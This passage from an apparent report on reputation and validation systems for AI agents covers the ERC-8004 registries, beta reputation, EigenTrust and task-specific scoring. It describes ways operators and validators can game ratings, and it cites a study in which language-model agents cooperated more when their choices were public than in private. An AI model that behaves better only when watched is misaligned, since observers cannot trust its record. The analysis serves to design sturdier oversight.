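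Committees mostly fail when their members make the same mistakes. Suppose five judges are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. If all five are agents running the same language model, they may miss the same flaw, and the committee is then hardly better than one judge.

### The Validation Registry

ERC-8004 has a third contract, the Validation Registry, in which agents can ask for such checks and validators can record their answers. A validator can use any of these methods, or check a TEE's report. The procedure, according to the draft on Ethereum's proposals site, has three steps:

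1. Beta's owner, or someone the owner has authorised, submits a request with Beta's agent number, the validator's blockchain address and a link to a file with everything the validator needs, including the job's inputs and outputs. The request also contains the file's hash, which commits Beta to that data. The hash is optional if the file's address already depends on its content.
2. The validator fetches the file, compares its hash with the request and carries out the check.
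3. The validator submits a number from 0 to 100, where 0 can stand for failure and 100 for success. It can add a tag and a link to its evidence. The contract accepts an answer only from the address in the request.

Other smart contracts can then read the answer, for example before they release a payment. The validator can answer the same request more than once, so it can give a provisional answer and later a final one. A contract that relies on the first answer may pay for work that later fails validation.

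The number also needs explaining. A 60 could mean that three of five judges approved, or that a single judge found the work mediocre.

A bigger weakness is that the agent's side chooses both the validator and the data. Beta's operator could name a friend's address, or submit only its best reports. In *ERC-8004*, the forum thread, a critic of the standard's first draft pointed out that an agent might get an easier task validated than the one the customer had paid for. The hash in the later draft doesn't prevent this, since it only shows that the file hasn't changed. The purchasing agent has to check that the file contains its order. The firm should also insist on encryption, because a public report on unrepaired flaws would help thieves.

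The Validation Registry still had no confirmed deployment on the main networks of Ethereum, Base or BNB Chain in spring 2026. Quicknode's contract list, updated on 26 April, lists it as pending on those networks and available only on test networks while a working group completes the procedure for TEE attestation. 0G Labs named only the Identity and Reputation registries when it described its own deployment of the standard in July. No later launch of the Validation Registry has been confirmed.

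### Who checks the validators, and who pays them?

The ERC-8004 draft leaves payment and penalties to whoever runs a validation service, and it doesn't require more than one validator. If the only validator takes a bribe or works with the agent, its answer can't be trusted. *ERC-8294*, a draft extension from Pocket Network, would let a customer set the number of validators, the minimum number of separate operators running them, and a deadline. Pocket Network has an interest in the proposal, since its own network could supply the validators.

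In this design, an aggregator collects the validators' signed answers and publishes them together. Anyone can verify the signatures, but they can't tell whether the aggregator left out some answers. Suppose seven validators examine Beta's report, and four reject it while three approve it. If the rules require only three answers, a dishonest aggregator can publish the three approvals and report a unanimous pass.

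One remedy discussed in the *ERC-8294* thread is to derive the list of validators from the request's hash and the state of the registry, so that anyone can see who should have answered. But Beta's operator writes the request and could keep changing a comment in it until the hash selects friendly validators. If 20 of 100 validators are friendly and the rule selects five, about one request in nineteen gives the operator a majority. The selection should therefore also depend on a random number that becomes known only after the request is final. Another remedy is for validators to publish a commitment to their answers before the aggregator publishes its bundle.

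If Beta pays the validator, the validator has a reason to please Beta, so it would be better for the customer to pay, or at least to choose the validator. If validators earn money only by exposing bad results, they may stop looking when most results are good. For example, if a check costs a validator $50 and exposing a bad result earns $2,000, checking is profitable only if more than one result in forty is bad.

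A fixed fee for every answer avoids that, but a validator can earn it by answering 100 without looking at the work. Suppose 5% of jobs are bad and the network secretly rechecks 2% of all answers. A lazy validator is then caught about once in a thousand answers. If it loses its deposit when caught, the deposit has to exceed $50,000 to make an honest check that costs $50 the better choice. Even that might not stop a validator from taking a $100,000 bribe to approve a contract that holds $10 million.

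Penalties also require proof that the answer was wrong. A dispute over one step of a computation can provide that proof, but honest experts may disagree about how serious a flaw is. A network that punished the minority would encourage its members to guess the others' answers. *ERC-8294* has not settled how penalties should work. A contributor to its thread proposes that validators state whether they rerun work, attest to it or judge it, and that judges link to a record of how their earlier verdicts turned out. The firm would then have to assess the judge's record much as it assesses Beta's.

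## Turning feedback into a reputation

Beta's thirty audits may have left thirty separate ratings and a few complaints. To reach a decision, the purchasing agent needs a way to summarise these reports from other customers. The summary is a reputation, and different ways of computing it can rank the same two auditors differently.

### Prediction and incentive

A reputation helps customers predict how an agent will perform. It also gives the agent's operator a reason to behave well, since bad ratings drive away future customers. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) links this incentive to what the political scientist Robert Axelrod called "the shadow of the future".

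The two jobs can require treating the same rating differently. Suppose Beta failed an audit last year because its operator had used a cheap model to save money, and the operator has since bought a better one. The failure is weak evidence about the new model, so a customer who only wants a forecast can mostly ignore it. But if every customer ignores it, the operator faces no penalty for having used the cheap model.

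The operator has an incentive to protect the rating because it loses money when customers leave, but the rating affects the agent's own decisions only if somebody makes it part of the agent's task. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) does this in experiments with merchant agents that write product listings. Each merchant is told to maximise long-run sales and that sales depend on a star rating from 0 to 5. It isn't told that invented product claims lower the rating, so it has to work that out from the penalties.

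### What the Reputation Registry records

ERC-8004 keeps its ratings in a smart contract called the Reputation Registry. To rate Beta, a customer sends the contract a transaction with Beta's agent number and the following:

- a whole number *v*, which may be negative, and a number of decimal places *d*;
- up to two tags, such as "quality" or "speed", that name what the number measures;
- the address of the service that the customer used;
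- a link to a longer report, with the report's hash.

The contract adds the sender's blockchain address and a counter for that sender's ratings of Beta. Because the address comes from the transaction, nobody can submit a rating in another account's name without that account's key.

A reader recovers the intended value by computing

$$\tilde{v} = \frac{v}{10^{d}}$$

For example, SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* lists an uptime of 99.77% as *v* = 9977 with *d* = 2. The contract accepts any *v* up to 10³⁸ in size and does not enforce a scale. The same field therefore holds scores out of 100, response times in milliseconds and revenues in dollars.

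The contract stores only the number, the tags and whether the customer has withdrawn the rating. It writes the rest to the chain's event log, which ordinary software can read but smart contracts can't. A contract that decides whether to pay Beta could therefore read a customer's rating of 40, but not the reason for it. The linked report can name the task and include proof of payment. If the report is on an ordinary web server, it may later disappear, and the hash can't be used to recover it.

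A customer can revoke a rating, which removes it from the average but leaves it visible on the chain. According to Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry*, the company's directory of agents lowers an agent's reliability score if its history contains many revocations. That seems unfair to Beta if a customer rated the wrong agent and corrected the mistake. The contract checks only the sender's address, so the victim of a stolen key can revoke the thief's ratings if they still have a copy of the key, although Quicknode warns that they can't. The thief can also revoke the victim's genuine ratings.

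Anyone can attach a response to a rating. CryptoSlate lists refunds, spam flags and rebuttals as example uses. A response doesn't change the average, so Beta's proof of a refund helps only with readers who open the response.

### The summary function

The registry has no official score for an agent. It offers a function, getSummary, that averages the ratings the caller selects. Xiong and colleagues describe the calculation as a plain mean:

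$$\text{score} = \frac{\tilde{v}_1 + \tilde{v}_2 + \dots + \tilde{v}_n}{n}$$

The *n* values come from the agent's unrevoked ratings by the chosen reviewers under the chosen tags. Two customers who choose different reviewers can get different scores for Beta, and both scores are correct.

The later 2025 draft on Ethereum's proposals site made the list of reviewers optional, with a warning that leaving it out invited spam, but the deployed function requires it. Docs.rs' *erc8004 0.4.0*, the documentation for a software library for the registries, repeats the requirement and shows that the function returns the number of ratings as well as their average.

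The purchasing agent therefore has to decide which reviewers it trusts before it asks about Beta. The draft anticipated that other services would rate the reviewers, but Xiong and colleagues found in May 2026 that no such services existed yet. A caller can collect the addresses of all Beta's reviewers from the public log and pass them in, but then no reviews are filtered out.

The ratings are also separate on each blockchain. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal for merging them, notes that an agent's strong record on Ethereum does not count in a contract on Base.

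### Who may rate an agent

In the first draft of ERC-8004, from August 2025, De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis required an agent to approve a client before the client could rate it. The agent gave this approval when it accepted a job. The chain recorded only the approval, and the client published the rating in a file it hosted.

The later draft moved the score onto the chain, on a scale from 0 to 100, but still required the agent's permission. The agent's side signed an authorisation that named the client, set an expiry date and limited how many ratings the client could submit. The contract rejected any rating without this authorisation.

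This requirement kept out strangers who had never dealt with the agent, but it gave the agent power over its critics. Beta could refuse to sign for a customer who seemed likely to complain. It could also set a short expiry date, which matters for an audit because a missed flaw may come to light only months later. A careful customer could insist on a long authorisation before paying, but many wouldn't think of it. Beta's operator could also authorise as many friendly accounts as it liked. According to the draft, authorisation only partly reduced spam. In *ERC-8004*, the standard's forum thread, a participant asked for the requirement to be removed, saying it discouraged feedback without improving it.

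The deployed contract doesn't require permission to rate an agent. It rejects ratings only from the agent's owner and from accounts the owner has approved to manage the agent. Dissatisfied customers can now always leave a rating, but so can a competitor or a friend of the operator, even if they never hired Beta.

Requiring a payment receipt for each rating could be a compromise between the two. The agent couldn't stop paying customers from rating it, and strangers would at least have to buy something first. Xiong and colleagues recommend that each rating refer to a settled payment or an attested task. The linked report already has a place for proof of payment, but the registry doesn't require or check it.

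### The plain mean

A small invented set of ratings shows how much the choice of method matters. Three agents, X, Y and Z, have hired Alpha and Beta as auditors. X and Y have also done jobs for each other.

| Reviewer | Alpha's audits | Beta's audits | Other jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 good, 1 bad | 3 good, 1 bad | Y: 1 good |
| Y | none | 3 good, 1 bad | X: 2 good |
| Z | 7 good | none | none |

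If a good job counts as 1 and a bad one as 0, Alpha's mean is 9/10 = 0.90 and Beta's is 6/8 = 0.75, so Alpha looks better. But if the purchasing agent trusts only X and Y and names them in getSummary, Alpha's mean falls to 2/3 = 0.67 and Beta is ahead.

The mean is easy to compute and explain, but it makes sense only if all reviewers use the same scale, and they often don't. Xiong and colleagues found 19 ratings on Ethereum with the tag "review", apparently a mix of scores out of 5 and scores out of 100. Their median was 4 and their mean 36.5, and neither number describes how satisfied the reviewers were. Selecting a single tag doesn't solve this, since all 19 ratings had that tag. The mean is also easy to manipulate, because one extreme value can move it almost anywhere.

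Even on a common scale, scoring habits differ between chains. On BNB Chain most scores were between 70 and 80, while on Ethereum a large share were exactly 100. An average of 80 would therefore be good on BNB Chain but rather poor on Ethereum.

### The beta reputation

Jøsang and Ismail treat each job as evidence about an unknown success rate *p*. Before any ratings arrive, every value of *p* between 0 and 1 counts as equally likely. After *s* successes and *f* failures, the probability density of *p* is a beta distribution (the name has nothing to do with the agent Beta):

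$$g(p) = \frac{\Gamma(s+f+2)}{\Gamma(s+1)\,\Gamma(f+1)}\; p^{s}(1-p)^{f}$$

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. The fraction only makes the total probability equal 1. The average of this distribution serves as the reputation:

$$E(p) = \frac{s+1}{s+f+2}$$

The formula starts every agent with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so a new agent gets 1/2. In the paper's own example, an agent with seven successes and one failure gets 8/10 = 0.8. This is the average value of the success rate, though the paper calls it the most likely value, which is 7/8. In the small data set, Alpha gets 10/12 = 0.83 and Beta gets 7/10 = 0.70.

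A rating can be partial, so a customer who was 80% satisfied can contribute 0.8 of a success and 0.2 of a failure. To combine reports from different customers, one adds up their successes and failures, as long as the reports are independent and no job appears twice.

### Why 9 in 10 is weaker than 900 in 1,000

An agent with 9 successes in 10 jobs and one with 900 in 1,000 both have a mean of 0.90. Their beta reputations are 0.83 and 0.90 respectively, because the two imaginary jobs matter less as real ones accumulate.

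The bigger difference is in the spread of the distribution:

| Record | Mean | Beta reputation | 95% range for the success rate | Chance that it is below 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 in 10 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 59% to 98% | 32% |
| 900 in 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 88% to 92% | almost 0 |

If the firm requires an auditor that succeeds at least 80% of the time, there is roughly a one-in-three risk that the agent with ten jobs falls short. Its beta reputation of 0.83 is above that threshold and doesn't show the risk, so the purchasing agent should look at the number of ratings as well as the score.

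Most records on ERC-8004 cover far fewer than ten jobs. In Xiong and colleagues' data, the average rated agent had 2.0 ratings on Ethereum, 4.3 on Base and 6.8 on BNB Chain. Two perfect ratings give a mean of 1 but a beta reputation of 0.75.

A long record can also contain less evidence than it seems to. One reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times. If these ratings repeat one customer's opinion, they don't support the narrow range in the table, because the calculation assumes that all 1,181 are independent.

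### Letting old evidence fade

An agent's behaviour can change, so Jøsang and Ismail give recent ratings more weight. They choose a forgetting factor λ between 0 and 1. With *n* ratings in order of arrival, where *s_i* and *f_i* are the positive and negative parts of the *i*-th, the totals become

$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,\lambda^{\,n-i} \qquad f = \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i\,\lambda^{\,n-i}$$

With λ = 1 old ratings keep their full weight, and with λ = 0 only the latest rating counts. The system doesn't have to store old ratings, because each time a new one arrives, it multiplies both totals by λ and adds the new values.

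Suppose that Alpha's one failure was its latest audit and Beta's two failures were its first two audits. With λ = 0.8, Alpha has 3.46 successes and 1 failure, for a reputation of 0.69. Beta has 3.69 successes and 0.47 failures, for a reputation of 0.76, so Beta is now ahead on the same ratings.

Multiplying old evidence by a fixed factor λ at each update caps the evidence an agent can build up, and stronger fading lowers the cap. With λ = 0.8 the cap is 5 jobs, so even an agent with a thousand perfect audits can't score above 6/7, or about 0.86. A λ closer to 1 lets longer records count, but the score then takes longer to show that an agent has become worse.

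An operator can also bury a failure under small jobs, much as it could under trivial updates. After a failed $20,000 audit, ten jobs at $20 each would reduce the failure to 11% of its original weight. The paper gives more weight to ratings of more valuable jobs, so the audit counts for more at first, but each new rating still shrinks the weight of all earlier ratings by the same factor, however small the new job was. If ratings instead lost weight with time, say by a fixed percentage each month, an operator couldn't bury a failure this way.

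### EigenTrust

So far, Z's seven good ratings have counted as much as anyone's, although nobody in the data set has any experience with Z. Jøsang and Ismail also offer a way to discount reports from doubtful reviewers. Suppose a customer has had *R* good and *S* bad experiences with a reviewer's advice. If the reviewer reports *s* successes and *f* failures, the customer counts only

$$s' = \frac{2Rs}{(S+2)(s+f+2)+2R}$$

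successes, and computes the failures in the same way with *f* in place of the *s* in the numerator. If X has given the firm good advice eight times and never bad advice, X's report on Beta shrinks from 3 successes and 1 failure to about 1.7 and 0.6. A report from Z, with *R* = 0, counts for nothing.

EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina published in 2003, does something similar for a whole network. They designed it for file-sharing networks, where some users passed off fake files as real ones. It works as follows:

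1. Each participant *i* subtracts its bad experiences with *j* from its good ones. Call the result *d_ij*.
2. It replaces negative results with zero and divides by the total, so that everyone hands out trust that adds up to 1:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max(d_{ij}, 0)}{\sum_k \max(d_{ik}, 0)}$$

3. Each participant's standing *t_j* is the trust it receives from others, weighted by their own standing, plus a share for participants on a list that the designers trust from the start:

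$$t_j = (1-a)\sum_i c_{ij}\,t_i + a\,p_j$$

The numbers *p_j* divide the starting trust among those on the list, and *a* determines how much the list matters. Everyone's standing depends on everyone else's, so the program starts with a guess and repeats the calculation until the results stop changing. Without the list, a group that rated only its own members could collect trust and never pass any to anyone outside it.

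In the data set, let X be the only participant on the list and let *a* = 0.2. X's results are 1 for Alpha, 2 for Beta and 1 for Y, so X gives them 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 of its trust. Y splits its trust equally between X and Beta, and Z gives all of its trust to Alpha. Alpha and Beta have rated nobody, so the algorithm assigns their trust to the list, which contains only X.

The calculation settles at 0.53 for X, 0.26 for Beta, 0.11 each for Alpha and Y, and 0 for Z. Z's ratings have no effect because nobody trusts Z. The four methods therefore give these results:

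| Method | Alpha | Beta |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Beta reputation | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Beta reputation, λ = 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| EigenTrust | 0.11 | 0.26 |

The EigenTrust values are shares of the network's trust, so they suggest that Beta is the safer choice but don't measure how often it fails. Each agent's share also tends to shrink as the network grows. The method loses some information about bad experiences, since someone who has seen an agent fail once and someone who has seen it fail fifty times both give it zero. If Z is an honest new customer, the method has also ignored seven genuine successes.

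An agent's reputation as a seller is also an imperfect guide to its honesty as a reviewer. Y gains influence over Beta's score because it once did a good job for X, though that job may have had nothing to do with judging audits. Jøsang and Ismail avoid this problem by discounting a reviewer's feedback according to the quality of its advice, but a customer needs some way to find out which advice was good.

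EigenTrust would also have little data to use on ERC-8004 at present. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* analyzed the registries' feedback and found a sparse network in which agents rarely interacted with one another. Someone would also have to choose the starting list, which would give the listed accounts considerable power over a registry meant to be open to all.

### Do language-model agents use reputations?

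A purchasing agent built on a language model may not follow any of these formulas and may simply read a score and decide. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) simulates a market with this kind of choice. Buyer agents see what each seller advertises and its rating, but discover the true quality only after paying. Prices are fixed, so a seller can't attract buyers with a discount. In one version of the market, sellers can also offer a warranty. However, the buyers are instructed to use the ratings, so a buyer that prefers well-rated sellers may only be following instructions.

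*SODE* (2026) tests how models respond to an opponent's public score when they can't choose the opponent. The model sees the score, which can be negative or positive, and decides whether to cooperate. Models cooperated more with high-scoring opponents than with low-scoring ones. The difference was larger for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, than for ordinary instruction-tuned models.

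So the models use the information, but this alone doesn't mean that cooperation rises. Suppose a model cooperates half the time when it sees no scores, 70% of the time with well-rated opponents and 30% with badly rated ones. If half of its opponents have good scores, it still cooperates half the time overall, though the scores would have protected it from bad partners.

*SODE* also compared public choices with private ones and found signs that models cooperate more when their choices are public. This effect was weaker and less consistent in the instruction-tuned models, which sometimes cooperated more in private. If a model behaves better in public, a reputation based on observed jobs will overstate how well it behaves on unobserved ones.

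*CoopEval* (2026) compares several ways to sustain cooperation in games where each player gains by cheating. Reputation, where a player sees information about a co-player's past, was significantly less effective than repetition, where a player can respond to what its partner did in earlier rounds.

The models seem to have had trouble interpreting the histories. In the reputation games, 58% of their explanations for their choices mentioned uncertainty about the other players' intentions or strategies. They even cooperated less with players that had cooperated in the last round than with players that had no history. A version with more detailed histories worked slightly worse than a simpler one, although *CoopEval* says the way it worded the histories may be the reason. *SODE* gave its models a ready-made score, which may be easier to use, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to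 be sure.

*CoopEval* also found that reputation systems worked better when further rounds were less likely. A player that worries about its reputation should do the opposite and cooperate more when it expects more rounds, because a bad reputation would then hurt it more. Concern for their future reputation was therefore probably not what made these models cooperate. A marketplace that wants ratings to improve behaviour would do better to rely on the operator, who can see the lost sales and change the agent's instructions or model.

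## Separate reputations for separate kinds of task

A single score for Alpha would combine its 500 debugging jobs with its ten audits, so the debugging jobs would determine it almost alone. But the purchasing agent needs an auditor, and an agent can be good at one of these tasks and poor at the other. A debugger starts from a known failure and can stop when the program works, while an auditor has no known failure to start from and can't be sure that there is nothing left to find.

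A context-conditioned reputation counts only, or mainly, evidence from jobs like the one on offer. Somebody then has to decide which jobs are alike.

### What makes two jobs alike

The context of a piece of evidence is the set of circumstances to which it applies. Four of these matter most for an agent's record:

- **Task type.** This is what the agent had to do, such as debugging or security auditing.
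- **Value at stake.** This is what the agent could have taken or destroyed, which can be far more than its fee. An auditor that earns $20,000 may find a flaw worth $10 million to a thief.
- **How someone checked the result.** An automated scanner and a human expert can both report "no flaws missed", but the expert's report usually means more.
- **Version of the agent.** A hash can show whether the program that earned the record is the one now bidding.

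A good match on one of these doesn't make up for a poor match on another. Even Beta's thirty expert-reviewed audits would be weaker evidence if its operator had changed the model since. They would also be weak evidence of Beta's honesty with $10 million if all thirty contracts held only $5,000 each.

### Earlier models

The idea is older than language models. In 2001, Sabater and Sierra, in *REGRET*, described reputation as something with many facets. An airline's reputation, for example, combines its reputations for good planes, for not losing luggage and for good food. Each customer decides how much each facet matters. In their example of an online seller, the overall reputation is

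$$R_{seller} = 0.2\,R_{delivery} + 0.2\,R_{price} + 0.6\,R_{quality}$$

with every rating between −1 and 1. If Beta has −0.5 for delivery, 0.5 for price and 0.8 for quality, it gets 0.48. A customer who needs the audit before a fixed release date might put 0.6 on delivery and 0.2 on each of the others, and Beta would then get −0.04.

REGRET also calculates how reliable each reputation is, which rises with the number of ratings up to a limit and falls if the ratings vary a lot. However, the facets in these examples are aspects of a single service, whereas Alpha has provided two different services. *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025) has a similar limitation. It calls its scores context-aware, but the features it lists, such as completion rate and timeliness, describe how an agent works and not what kind of work it does.

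The best evidence that task types matter comes from studies of human freelancers. In *Reputation Transferability in Online Labor Markets*, Kokkodis and Ipeirotis (2016) used freelancers' earlier ratings in each job category to predict how well they would do. On more than a million completed tasks from the platform oDesk, their predictions were up to 25% more accurate than baselines that used the feedback scores. In *Dynamic, Multi-dimensional, and Skillset-specific Reputation Systems for Online Work*, Kokkodis adds that ordinary scores assume a worker's quality never changes and tend to be too positive to tell workers apart.

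AI agents may differ from freelancers here, because many run on the same few models. Several designers have still proposed separate records for each kind of task an agent does. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) suggests a profile for each task type, since an agent might be trusted with code review but not with creative writing. AgentReputation, the framework behind the Alpha and Beta example, goes into more detail.

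### AgentReputation

Chishti and colleagues divide the system into three layers. In one, customers, agents and verifiers interact, and the customer specifies the task and how to check it. Another computes reputations and applies them to decisions. The last stores the records, keeping bulky evidence off the blockchain and hashes of it on the chain. A marketplace could keep a signed log instead of using a blockchain, but the marketplace's operator could delete entries.

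Every job starts with a verification regime, which states the properties to check, the method and what counts as success. A regime for functional correctness might only run a set of tests, while one for medical work might require a physician's review. When the check is finished, the system records an evidence event:

$$e = \langle \text{agent},\ \text{task},\ \text{regime},\ \text{outcome},\ \text{strength},\ \text{timestamp},\ \text{integrity} \rangle$$

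Most of the field names are self-explanatory. Strength measures how much the regime reveals and how hard it is to manipulate. Integrity records later disputes, reversals and financial penalties. The event has no separate field for the value at stake or the agent's version. A designer could put the value in the task description, but the version's hash seems important enough to have its own field.

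The system sorts these events onto reputation cards, one for each type of work. A card shows the agent's success rate, how strong the checks were and how recent the evidence is. For a security audit, the system reads only the security card. It gives more weight to strong checks and recent jobs, and an integrity violation lowers the score directly.

A policy engine then uses the card to rank the bidders, set the winner's access to data and tools, and determine how thoroughly someone will check the work. It can also require collateral. For the $10 million contract, the customer asks for expert manual review with adversarial testing. Alpha has no audits that experts checked, so the engine either rejects it or requires a large deposit, while Beta needs only a standard deposit. Alpha could still build up its security card by taking less important audits under expert review.

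Chishti and colleagues call this a conceptual framework and report no experiment. They also give no formula for the score on a card. A main obstacle to writing one is that they define strength only as an order, with static analysis (a program that inspects code without running it) below automated tests, and automated tests below adversarial review by experts. We can't tell from an order whether one expert review is worth two static analyses or twenty. The order may also depend on the property being checked. Running tests is a good way to check whether a bug is gone, but static analysis might find a security flaw that none of the tests triggers.

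### Alpha and Beta with numbers

One way to fill the gap is to give each kind of check a weight *w* between 0 and 1 and use the weights in the beta formula. Let *C* be the events on the card, *o_i* the outcome of event *i* from 0 to 1, and *t_i* its age. The card then has

$$s = \sum_{i \in C} w_i\,\lambda^{t_i}\,o_i \qquad f = \sum_{i \in C} w_i\,\lambda^{t_i}\,(1-o_i)$$

successes and failures, where λ makes old evidence fade, and the score is (*s* + 1)/(*s* + *f* + 2).

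Chishti and colleagues give no success rate for Alpha's ten audits, so this example assumes that all ten passed. Beta's 85% success rate over 30 audits would mean 25.5 successes, which is rounded here to 26. A scanner's approval has a weight of 0.2 and an expert's a weight of 1. These numbers are only illustrative, and the calculation ignores the age of the jobs.

| Evidence that counts | Alpha | Beta |
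|---|---|---|
| All jobs at full weight | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Security audits at full weight | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Security audits, with scans at weight 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.84 |

Alpha ranks above Beta on a single score. It still does when task types are scored separately, because its ten passes out of ten look better than Beta's 26 out of 30. Beta ranks higher only when results are also weighted by the strength of the checks. Alpha's ten scans then count as two successes, which raises the chance that its true success rate is below 80% from 9% to 51%. The chance for Beta is 23%.

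Alpha would win at any weight above 0.44, but nobody has measured the right weight for a scanner. Chishti and colleagues suggest studying how verification regimes hold up when agents face them repeatedly and optimise for them.

Weights also let an operator make up for a weak check with volume. If Alpha passes another thirteen scans, it has 4.6 weighted successes and a score of 0.85, which puts it ahead again even though no expert has looked at its work. If the scanner approves nearly every report, those extra passes reveal almost nothing. Capping the total weight of scanner evidence would prevent this. So would the rule in the original example, where the job requires expert review and no number of scans can replace it.

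### What separate records cost

Splitting a record leaves little evidence in each part. Ten task types, three ranges of value, three kinds of check and four versions make 360 possible contexts, and Beta's 80 jobs provide little evidence about most of them. The problem is worse on ERC-8004, where most rated agents have few ratings to split. A new agent has no ratings in any context. Chishti and colleagues suggest that newcomers could start with demonstration jobs or restricted tasks, but leave open what would work best.

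Operators can also exploit the boundaries between contexts. If Beta's operator can label a job after seeing the result, it can record a failed audit as a "code review". It is safer for the customer to set the label in the order. Even then, the operator could seek out easy jobs within a label. Auditing a fifty-line copy of a well-known contract counts as a security audit, but it is poor preparation for auditing the firm's contract. Very narrow labels create the opposite problem, because almost any agent can rank first if no other agent does the same kind of task.

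Customers also need to use the same labels, and reviewers on ERC-8004 often don't. Chishti and colleagues want a machine-readable vocabulary for specifying a regime's task class, properties, required evidence and passing threshold, but no standard for this exists yet.

Seliuchenko (2026), in *TrustFlow*, tries to do without fixed labels. TrustFlow converts the text of each interaction into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. An agent's reputation is a list of the same length, *R*, which builds up from its interactions and from the reputations of the agents that deal with it. A customer's request also becomes an embedding *q*, and the agent's score for this request is

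$$\text{score} = R \cdot q$$

where the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. An agent that does medical statistics doesn't have to choose between the labels "medicine" and "data science", because its reputation can point in a direction between them.

An agent with a large general record can still outrank a specialist. Suppose reputation has only two numbers, one for debugging and one for auditing. For a pure auditing request *q* = (0, 1), an agent with *R* = (40, 6) scores 6 and a specialist with *R* = (0, 5) scores 5. Real embeddings make this worse, because texts on different subjects often share part of their direction. Seliuchenko reports that without a correction for this overlap, mixing relevance and size could lower precision by up to 58 percentage points, and recommends, as a precaution, finding relevant agents by direction first and using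 the size of their reputation only to rank them.

In a test with 50 agents in eight fields, the method was up to 98% precise when there were many interactions and up to 78% when there were few. Precision here measures whether the top five agents belong to the right field, not how good their work is. The method also depends on readable text. For encrypted interactions, it estimates the topic from the two agents' profiles and counts the interaction at 30% of the normal weight. This would probably apply to a confidential audit.

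### Borrowing evidence from related work

Ignoring Alpha's debugging record entirely seems wasteful, since an agent that fixes code well probably understands code. Partial pooling is a compromise between one score for everything and a separate score for each task type. It counts evidence from related work, but gives it less weight than evidence from the same type of task.

Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, count direct evidence in full and multiply evidence from related skills by a weight β. For an agent with *n* jobs of the kind on offer and an average result of *o*, the estimated success rate is

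$$\text{estimate} = \frac{n\,o + \beta\,(n_1 o_1 + n_2 o_2 + \dots)}{n + \beta\,(n_1 + n_2 + \dots)}$$

where the numbered terms are its jobs and average results for each related skill. If β is 0, each skill has a separate record. If β is 1 and all skills count as related, there is a single score. Partial pooling uses a value in between, such as 0.1. As direct evidence accumulates, the borrowed part matters less.

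The choice of β needs care when one record is much longer than another. The next table adds debugging evidence to the weighted security evidence and still counts the imaginary success and failure from the beta formula.

| Debugging evidence borrowed | Alpha | Beta |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| 1% of each job | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 10% of each job | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| At most two jobs' worth | 0.81 | 0.85 |

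At 10%, Alpha's 500 debugging jobs count as 50 audits, which is more than Beta has done. Even at 1%, they count as five, enough for a tie. The last row uses debugging only as a rough first guess at auditing ability, worth at most two audits however long the record is. Alpha therefore can't overtake Beta on debugging alone.

Xia and Wang first tested pooling in a simulation with 12 agents and four skills. They measured regret, the gap in true skill between the best agent and the one chosen. When the agents differed a lot and each had done only one job per skill, regret was 0.107 with pooling and 0.176 with separate records. The advantage disappeared with more jobs per skill, and a single score was good enough when agents were similar. Borrowing a fixed share between unrelated skills was slightly harmful.

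Xia and Wang then looked at 14 real agents on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate apps for tasks such as payments, notes and phone calls. Choosing the best agent for each app gave an average score of 0.784, compared with 0.743 for the best single agent overall. They call this a small but genuine gain.

The gain from choosing a separate agent for each app may be smaller than it looks. Xia and Wang chose the best agent for each app and scored it on the same runs, so the result could never be worse than with a single agent, and luck alone would make it somewhat better. The gain was 0.06 to 0.09 in three subsets with 9 to 12 runs per agent and app, 0.04 with 24 runs, and only 0.01 in a separate set of tasks with about 48 runs. Xia and Wang explain this pattern by how closely the skills are related, but chance would produce a very similar pattern. Choosing the agents on half of the tasks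 and scoring them on the other half would show how much of the gain is real.

In the same data, agents that did well with one app tended to do well with others, with an average correlation of 0.79. This suggests that Chishti and colleagues go too far when they say that performance in one domain is no indicator of performance in another, although two phone apps are more alike than debugging and auditing.

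Borrowing also creates an opening for attackers. Suppose an agent has done *B* perfect jobs with a note-taking app and none with a phone app. Its estimate for phone tasks is then

$$\frac{\beta B \cdot 1}{\beta B} = 1$$

for any β above zero, so a single easy job gives it a perfect score. In Xia and Wang's test, phone tasks went to an agent with no skill at them, and regret jumped from 0 to 0.94. Estimating β from the data didn't help, because the two skills really are related among honest agents.

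Only one of the four defences tested worked. It stopped an agent from borrowing reputation from other kinds of task until it had done at least one job of the kind on offer. An attacker can get around this by doing one such job, even badly, but it then needed 64 perfect note-taking jobs to win phone tasks again. After two failed phone jobs, 64 were no longer enough.

Part of the problem is that the formula doesn't add imaginary jobs, which would keep a short record from producing a high score. With one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, a single perfect borrowed job at a weight of 0.1 gives 1.1/2.1, or about 0.52, and an agent would need 44 such jobs to match Beta's 0.84. If the agent can borrow at most two jobs' worth, its score can't rise above 3/4 until it does some audits.

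### Should dishonesty stay in its context?

A firm that needs an audit has little reason to care if Beta writes poor marketing texts, but it does have reason to care if Beta stole a customer's access keys while debugging. The theft shows what Beta or its operator is willing to do, and keys are worth stealing in an audit too.

AgentReputation seems to record such an event only under the kind of task in which it happened. In the example of the $10 million contract, Chishti and colleagues enter an integrity violation on the agent's security card. On a literal reading, an agent that stole on debugging jobs would keep a clean security card. Operators could also plan to cheat in a kind of work they were about to give up.

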